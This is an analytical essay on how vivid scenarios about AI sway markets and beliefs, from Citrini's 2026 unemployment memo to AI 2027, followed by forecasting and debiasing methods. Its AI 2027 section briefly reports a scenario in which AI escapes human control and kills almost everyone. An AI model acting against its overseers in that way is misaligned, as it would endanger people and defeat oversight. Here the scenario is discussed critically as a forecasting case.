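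The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The downturn happens because AI has improved so quickly that companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, and businesses that lose sales automate further. Software companies then default on their loans, and well-paid people struggle to pay their mortgages. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers.

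Much of the essay's force comes from its details, such as invented Bloomberg headlines with exact figures and a friend who loses a $180,000 job at the software company Salesforce and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. By the conjunction rule, each added detail makes the whole story less probable, but it also makes the story easier to picture.

### What moved the market on 23 February?

On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the primary reason. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously described a dip that may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

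In *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) explained that day's fall without mentioning Citrini. Over the weekend, President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. A snowstorm had canceled thousands of flights, and airline shares fell about 4% to 5%. The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% after the AI company Anthropic released a tool that finds weaknesses in software. Anthropic also said its Claude Code tool could help modernize programs faster when they are written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Shares of IBM, which earns money from maintaining such systems, fell 13.1%, their worst day since 2000.

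Investors were also worried about AI before the essay appeared. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, more than it did on the day after the essay, and Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) attributed the earlier fall to the same fear. In *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, a 17 February note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) complained that this narrative was driving markets while the economic data moved the other way.

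The best evidence that the essay mattered is that companies it named fell much more than the market. According to The Edge Singapore, DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo by at least 4%. Tariffs and COBOL do not obviously explain why DoorDash, a food delivery company, fell six times as far as the market. But Citrini chose companies that seemed vulnerable to AI, so they might have fallen sharply on any day when investors were worried about AI. A proper test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the essay left out.

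No published study seems to have done this. The closest is a small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026). An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved, given its usual relationship to a benchmark, and attributes the rest of its movement to the news. This one covered 31 companies over three trading days, 23 to 25 February. Eight technology companies that earn money from old computer systems fell 6.4% relative to the benchmark, and 16 financial companies that use such systems fell 2.6%. Subtracting the study's figures for the last two days shows that about 5.5 points of the technology companies' fall, and all of the financial companies' fall, came on Monday the 23rd.

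That was the day of both the COBOL announcement and the first trading after the essay, so the study cannot separate their effects. Its financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which Citrini had named. Its benchmark is seven software and infrastructure companies, including ServiceNow and Salesforce, which also appear in the essay. If the essay pushed down the benchmark, the study understates how far the other shares fell.

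The overall market recovered quickly. By Wednesday the S&P 500 stood at 6,946, about 0.5% above its level before the essay (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon*). IBM recovered more slowly, rising 2.7% on Tuesday (Fortune, 2026), which left it almost 11% below Friday's price. This fits the idea that investors learned something lasting about IBM from the COBOL announcement, while the essay gave them a reason to sell that most of the market soon disregarded. Two days of prices can't confirm this, since a large deal between Meta and the chipmaker AMD also helped shares on Tuesday.

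Investors could sell without believing the essay. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America, who compared the episode to a bank run set off by false rumors. In a run, a depositor who knows the bank is sound may still withdraw money because others are doing so.

### How good were the rebuttals?

In Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), Frank Flight replied that unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. He also argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. He added that replacing office workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise, and companies would keep workers who cost less than the computing needed to replace them.

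The data were weaker evidence against Citrini's scenario than they looked. In the scenario, the headline figures are still excellent in October 2026 and the crash comes in late 2027, so low unemployment in February 2026 is about as likely whether the scenario is right or wrong. The job postings are slightly stronger evidence, because software jobs weaken during 2026 in the essay.

Flight's objection from accounting is stronger. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also made it, as PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports. Somebody buys everything an economy produces, as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. Suppose output is 100, of which consumers buy 70. If output rises to 104 while consumption falls to 60, the other categories must grow from 30 to 44, or by almost half. In Citrini's scenario, technology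 companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. But Flight put AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion already, so the extra demand would have to come from somewhere else.

The objection rules out a long period in which output booms while total spending collapses, but not a slump in which both fall or a boom in which most of the gains go to the owners of capital. Yared said that AI would either raise production and incomes or fail to deliver, but did not say whose incomes would rise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, notes that some analysts pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialization when output per person grew but wages stagnated.

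Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs", which was inspired by Citrini but meant to be more economically coherent. A prediction market also let people bet on the Citrini story. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the scenario counts as having happened if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500.

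### The scenario in October 2026

Some of Citrini's steps have dates that have now passed:

| Citrini's scenario for October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 | It closed at 7,728 on 28 October |
| The software company ServiceNow falls 18% after its results | It fell more than 24% the next day |
| American job openings drop below 5.5 million | There were 7.7 million |

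Citrini's ServiceNow forecast seems to have been closer on the fall in the share price than on its cause. The first reports, such as 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026), even put the after-hours fall at just over 18%. Citrini's explanation was that customers had cut staff and so needed fewer software licenses, but 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* attributes the weak profit to lower interest income and the cost of an acquisition. Investors also worried that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. Such a slowdown could be an early sign of pressure from AI, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company raised its own target for AI sales.

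The share index is poor evidence either way, because optimists who expected no crisis also expected shares to rise. Job openings are a better test, since the scenario depends on falling demand for office workers. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) gives a total 40% above Citrini's figure. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that the increase was led by finance and professional services, which are among the fields people thought most exposed to AI.

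Suppose someone had given the scenario a 10% chance, and thought that such a strong report had a 10% chance if the scenario was on course and a 70% chance if it was not. The report should lower their odds from 1:9 to 1:63, a probability of under 2%. That applies to the scenario on its original timetable, and the same events could still happen later. The monthly figures for openings are also estimates that can change.

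### One essay and one company's layoffs

Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had posted an essay on X that compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Lichtenberg reports that it drew 85 million views, though views, like retweets, measure exposure rather than belief. On 26 February the payments company Block announced it would cut about 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Shumer called the cuts one of the first major examples of AI-driven layoffs and said there would be more.

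The episode resembles the early part of Citrini's scenario, in which layoffs please investors. But an executive who had hired too many people would also have a reason to credit AI, because that sounds better than admitting the mistake. Lichtenberg's article also describes Nicole James, a former creative executive who lost her job in 2023 when her animation studio switched to AI, and who now works in a shop. James wondered whether a slump in entertainment was more to blame, and her case is little evidence of how many people AI has displaced.

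### AI 2027, a story with a model behind it

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, mixes story and analysis. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, and it then speeds up AI research. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills almost everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of their AI systems. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

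Unlike Citrini's essay, *AI 2027* came with long technical supplements, including models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its title sounded more certain than its authors were. They thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, but most of them put the even-odds date later. A story has to happen in a particular year, even when the forecast behind it spreads probability over many, and readers tend to remember the year.

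In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a detailed attack on the models. One of them extended a trend in "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete about half the time. This horizon had been doubling every several months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next takes six months, then the time needed for $n$ doublings is

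$$6 + 6(0.9) + 6(0.9)^2 + \dots = 60\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

The total never reaches 60 months, however large $n$ becomes, so the model predicts an infinite time horizon within five years. Its predictions also depend surprisingly little on how capable AI is today. Reaching a goal 10 doublings away takes 39 months. If today's systems were a thousand times less capable, the same goal would be 20 doublings away but would take only 53 months. With a constant doubling time, it would take 60 months in the first case and 120 in the second.

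Titotal argued that the forecasters had not justified this curve and that it fitted past data badly. Those are serious faults in a model that made the story look more scientific, but they do not refute the forecast, because AI that helps build better AI could well speed up progress, and the forecasters also relied on their own judgment. Eli Lifland, who led the forecasting work, accepted some of the criticisms. In December 2025 he and his colleagues released a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

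In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of its qualitative predictions were on track, but measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. For example, the story had AI scoring 85% on a well-known test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, when the best published scores were about 75%. If everything slowed in proportion, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become about 35, moving its arrival from March 2027 to around March 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but few popular stories about the future come with a public count of their errors.

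### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Skeptical stories can spread just as easily. In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report. Within days, on 19 August, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5% and shares in the software company Palantir fell 9.4%. Many commentators blamed the report, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also just said that investors were overexcited about AI.

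The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at an MIT project called NANDA. They reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They reported that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

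The 5% is a share of all organizations, including the 80% that had not run a pilot. Among those that had, 5 out of 20, or 25%, succeeded. The failure rate for pilots was therefore 75%, which is still high but lower than the 95% implied by the 5% figure. The same report found that about 40% of organizations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and that employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work.

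The report's definition of success was also hard to meet, since it required a measurable effect on performance or profit about six months after the pilot. The researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews, not company accounts. They also had an interest in the diagnosis, because NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommends systems that remember and learn, as such agents are supposed to do.

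Many companies probably weren't getting good value from AI in 2025, but the statistic "95% of pilots fail" spread like a story. It was short and surprising, it carried a famous university's name, and few people who repeated it said what the 95% was a percentage of.

### Did AI break RSA?

In late 2026 a rumor spread that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA used in online finance.

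Someone who had already heard the rumor that AI had broken RSA could easily take the announcement as confirmation, especially since the companies didn't name the algorithms. The announcement makes it more likely that the rumor was a garbled version of something true, but it doesn't show that AI broke RSA, which is the claim that matters to anyone deciding whether a bank's website is safe.

### Have careful forecasters done better?

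Forecasters who work from base rates and give explicit probabilities did badly at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. If stories mislead people about AI, these forecasters should have done better than people who rely on stories.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. The best system at the time could solve about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The best system scored 50.3% in June 2022, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take three or four years took one year.

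In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 2035, and they gave a 2.3% chance of it happening by 2025. For experts on AI, the figures were 2030 and 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, solving five of the six problems.

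One miss on an event given a 2.3% chance would not prove much, but the tournament's participants also underestimated progress on other AI tests, and superforecasters usually did so by more than the experts. These misses are not fully independent, because one general improvement raises several scores at once. Even so, the errors were in the same direction, much like those in the official projections for solar power. Base rates from ordinary technologies seem to have been a poor guide to one improving so fast.

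Stories sometimes made better predictions. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. It correctly predicted that chatbots would become widely popular, that AI would work through problems in intermediate steps and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China. Some progress came sooner than it predicted. It had AI matching expert human players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

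This doesn't mean people should trust stories about AI. Readers remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because its predictions held up well, and nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from 2021. Kokotajlo's next story predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred, while the panels had underestimated progress. Both his scenarios and the panels' forecasts made claims specific enough to be wrong, so their errors can be measured.

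### What do bond prices imply?

Interest rates offer another way to find out what people expect, because investors lose money if they are wrong. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is approximately

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2 + p$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about growth, and $p$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. People save less if they expect to be much richer, because they want to spend some of that wealth now, or if they expect to die, because they have little reason to save. Less saving pushes interest rates up. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, two extra percentage points of expected growth raise the rate by three points. Rates should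 therefore rise whether people believe that AI will make everyone rich or that it will kill everyone.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Greater uncertainty did not seem to explain the drop.

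This is evidence that bond investors were not acting on either of the most dramatic stories, but it has limits. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks. Investors learn from a release only if it differs from what they expected, so an impressive model that fell short of the rumors could lower yields. The simple model also treats the whole population as one average consumer. If AI's gains went mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income, rates could fall even as output soared. In Citrini's scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2% for a related reason, as workers lose income and spend less. On the Monday after the essay, the yield slipped from 4.08% to 4.03%, though the tariffs could also explain that.

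### Who gains from alarm?

The journalist Brian Merchant argued in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column that AI companies benefit when people fear their products. A company that warns that its technology could end the world is also telling customers and investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. In a 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that predictions of doom and of paradise both focus attention on a future superintelligence, while existing AI is undermining things that societies rely on, such as being able to take a well-written letter as a sign of effort.

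The events of February 2026 partly support Merchant's argument. Citrini began its essay by asking what would happen if optimism about AI proved right, and assumed that AI companies' products would work. Anthropic's COBOL announcement was both an advertisement to banks and a threat to IBM.

But alarm also hurts the companies, because it invites regulation and public hostility. Some of the people raising it have put their own money at risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Academic researchers with no AI company to promote, such as Yoshua Bengio, have given similar warnings. They may be wrong, but a wish to sell AI does not explain their warnings.

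A company's motive affects how strongly its warnings count as evidence. If it would call its new model dangerously capable whether or not this was true, the warning should change nobody's mind. The warning counts for more if the company would have preferred to stay silent, or if outsiders can repeat the test behind it. The same standard applies to reassurance. Citadel Securities wrote its rebuttal for clients who trade shares, and the White House was promoting AI as a source of growth, but whether their point about accounting is right depends on the arithmetic.

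## What helps careful analysis compete with a good story?

### Starting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how much longer they would need, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.

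Fox had known all this when he wrote down his optimistic estimate. Kahneman explains in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that Fox had not connected what he knew about other teams with his own team's future. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's approach the inside view, in which people look at their own plan and imagine how it will unfold. People taking the outside view start from how similar cases turned out, then adjust for what is different about this one. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that the inside view leads to overoptimistic forecasts because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. The textbook team's plan did not allow for the divorces and illnesses that later delayed the work.

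The team took eight more years to finish the book, and no school ever used it. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke that provides no evidence about whether the method works. The team also argued for only a few minutes after hearing Fox's answer and then carried on, which shows how easily people ignore an outside view.

One way to help careful analysis compete is to require planners to take the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar ones turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a procedure for this called reference-class forecasting. Planners choose a class of finished projects, work out how far their costs ran over, and place the new project within that range. If half of comparable railways cost at least 40% more than planned, a new railway needs an extra 40% in its budget to have an even chance of staying within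 it.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% in 39 later transport projects, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 public projects. British planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of projects did. In the United States, which did not use the method, planners had aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of projects stayed within budget.

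The comparison leaves out canceled projects, and the two British groups contained different kinds of project. Part of the improvement is also arithmetic, since raising every budget by 31% would cut an average overrun from 38% to 5%. A lower average overrun is still useful to a finance ministry, but individual projects remained very hard to predict, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

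Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, describes a Danish railway signaling project that used the method, but whose managers still expected to spend its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner and finish at least nine years late. Themsen concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate, but one failure is weak evidence against a method that mainly corrects the average error across projects.

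Forecasting from past cases is harder for new technologies. Flyvbjerg concedes that comparable cases are difficult to find, and that past cases cannot reveal an outcome more extreme than any so far. The forecast also depends heavily on which class of cases the forecaster chooses. Solar power's own record of falling costs was a good guide to its future, while base rates from ordinary technologies contributed to forecasters underestimating AI.

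### Taking a forecast apart

Citrini's memo from June 2028 can show how to combine a story's steps with a base rate. In the memo, American unemployment has passed 10%. A reader in February 2026 could have listed the steps that lead there and given each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. These figures are only illustrative:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
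| AI becomes able to do much of the work in offices | 50% |
| Companies use it mainly to cut staff | 40% |
| Most of those laid off cannot soon find similar work | 50% |
| Their lost income leads to widespread loan defaults | 40% |
| The government and central bank fail to keep unemployment below 10% | 50% |
| All five | 2% |

Unemployment could also pass 10% in other ways. AI might cause enough layoffs without a wave of defaults, and the reader might give that a 1% chance. A crisis unrelated to AI could also push it that high. In monthly figures since 1948, unemployment has risen above 10% twice, in 1982 and 2020. Those 78 years contain about 33 periods of 28 months, the time between the essay and the date of its memo, so the base rate is 2 in 33, or 6%. Only the 2020 rise started from unemployment as low as it was in early 2026, so the reader might lower this to 4%.

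The total is then 7%, and the story contributes only 2 points of that. On these figures, a reader who came away from the memo afraid of unemployment had more reason to worry about an ordinary crisis.

The calculation is imprecise. Adding 15 percentage points to each step's probability would raise the whole story's probability from 2% to 8%, and few people could say why 50% is a better estimate for a step than 65%. But for the whole story to have an even chance, the steps would need to average about 87%, which is much harder to defend.

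Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a forecast too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which came to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will probably help in the later ones, so the later chances should be higher. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the overall chance is 16%. Yudkowsky, who also warned about burdensome details, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

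### Arguing the opposite case

People who explain why something might happen become more confident that it will, so explaining why it might not happen should make them less confident. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a version of this on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. According to Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, they told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had favored the other side.

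Asking participants to be fair made no difference, and they still thought the evidence supported what they already believed. Those who imagined the opposite result no longer rated studies that supported their side more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. Lord and colleagues found a similar benefit in a second experiment, in which people tested a first impression of someone's personality. It seems that people wanted to be fair but did not think of the alternatives unless prompted. In the mock-jury experiments, participants also made less one-sided predictions after rating how strong the missing side's arguments would be.

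*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) had less encouraging results. It compared three remedies, including considering the opposite, and none significantly reduced the bias in how people judged evidence. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results, so publication did not depend on the outcome. Strong political commitments cannot fully explain the remedies' failure, because participants in the 1984 study had them too.

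Training may help more than a single instruction. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave a 40-minute training session to 71 analysts who assess risks for a European government and to 118 students. Afterwards, both groups were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm an idea. But everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. The researchers also did not measure whether the analysts' forecasts became more accurate.

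None of these experiments was about forecasting a new technology, but the method is easy to apply there. A reader of Citrini's memo could assume that it is June 2028 and unemployment is 4%, and then explain what happened. For example, companies may have found that AI still needed supervision, or cheaper services may have brought in enough new customers to keep people employed. This takes only a few minutes and gives the reader a second story to compare with the first.

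### Keeping score

Experts can tell confident stories for years if nobody counts their mistakes. Forecasting tournaments measure those mistakes by scoring people's predictions. In one sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, participants gave probabilities for 199 political and economic questions over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They received a Brier score, calculated by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, then adding the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the probabilities they believe.

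Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned some participants to about 45 minutes of training, which taught them to look for similar past cases and to average several estimates. They also assigned some to work in teams. These were the average scores in the second year, for forecasts made midway through a question's life:

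| Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In a team, no training | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Elite teams | 0.19 |

On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gives the correct answer a probability of 56% scores 0.39, and someone who always gives it 69% scores 0.19. The elite teams were made up of the top 2% from the first year, so their lead combines talent with the benefits of working together. The gains from training were smaller but lasted, with trained forecasters' scores 6% to 12% better over four years of the tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning project also improved on the simple average of everyone's forecasts by refining how it combined them.

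The questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days, so participants soon learned how accurate their forecasts were. People forecasting a technology ten years ahead don't get such quick feedback, and the panels that forecast AI's progress often greatly underestimated it.

Some forecasters complain that tournaments produce probabilities without reasons. A health minister who hears that a new disease has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic still needs to know how it spreads and what would stop it. Tournaments also include so many questions that participants do best by making a quick, reasonable estimate of each, and they get no credit for writing out a careful argument. Even if the probability is right, it has to compete with stories that explain what is going on.

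Asking people for their reasons does not guarantee agreement either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spend eight weeks examining why they disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

### Several scenarios instead of one

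The management scholar Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that people can use contrasting scenarios to counter one bias with another. Details make a future seem more likely than it is, but people are also too sure of the future they already expect, so a few detailed alternatives can reduce their overconfidence. In his experiments, working through scenarios often led people to widen their ranges for uncertain quantities. This is an improvement if the original ranges were too narrow, as they usually are.

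Scenarios can also raise possibilities that analysis of past data would miss. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, presented managers with a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. This happened in late 1973, though decades of fairly stable prices had given little hint of it. Shell's success is famous because the scenario came true, so it is weak evidence of how often scenarios help.

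Imagining different futures can make every one of them look likely, as happened to Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for rival futures added up to more than 100%. Mellers and colleagues tested a possible safeguard in the tournament by training some participants to imagine more futures while keeping the probabilities consistent. These forecasters did better than people with no training, though not as well as those trained to use similar past cases.

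Companies and governments often use scenarios to think about new technologies, but no experiment seems to have tested whether reading several accounts of AI's future makes people's forecasts more accurate. A fair set of accounts would include at least one in which little changes, though writers tend to leave that one out because it is dull.

### Correcting a story people already believe

In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse fire experiment, people mentioned the discredited cause, paint and gas, much less when a later report gave evidence of arson. Arson explained the fire equally well, so they no longer needed the old explanation.

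This suggests that a correction should say what did happen and, if possible, where the mistake came from. A correction to the claim about internet traffic might have said that traffic was doubling every year, and that the 100-day figure had been about right for 1995 and 1996 but was now out of date. But this method requires a true alternative, and sometimes nobody knows the cause or the result was luck. Forecasts are also difficult to correct this way, because nobody can explain what happens to unemployment by June 2028 until that date.

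Even if stories are easier to remember, a correction may not work better as a story. In a 2020 registered report, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues wrote each correction both as a story and as plain text with nearly the same information. They ran three experiments with 2,279 participants, covering invented events, common misconceptions and controversial claims, and tested people either immediately or two days later. The stories worked no better than the plain text in any experiment. What a correction explains therefore seems to matter more than whether it has characters and a plot.

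### Putting statistics inside a story

Communicators can use a story and a statistic together. In 2000 Mike Allen and colleagues tested 15 messages on 1,270 people and found that messages with both persuaded people more than messages with only one. The product-review experiments suggest that a story's details could also help people remember the statistic, though perhaps only whether it was good or bad, not the number.

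Choosing which story to tell raises an ethical problem because even a true story can mislead. If an operation causes serious complications in 3 of every 100 patients, a hospital could tell the story of one of the 3 or one of the 97, and leave readers with opposite impressions of the risk. Giving the figure next to the story helps, as does choosing a typical case and saying that it is typical. Even then, readers may give the single case too much weight.

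Michael Dahlstrom and Shirley Ho, who study science communication, argued in 2012 that scientists should first decide whether they want a story to help people understand or to persuade them. Readers absorbed in a story may be less likely to notice what is wrong with it, so a scientist who relies on this to persuade people of a true conclusion is using a method that works equally well for a false one. A story that shows how researchers reached a figure, including what they are unsure of, lets readers check the reasoning.

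The uncertainty also has to be hard to separate from the story. Otherwise, readers may remember only a single date, such as the year in the title of *AI 2027*.
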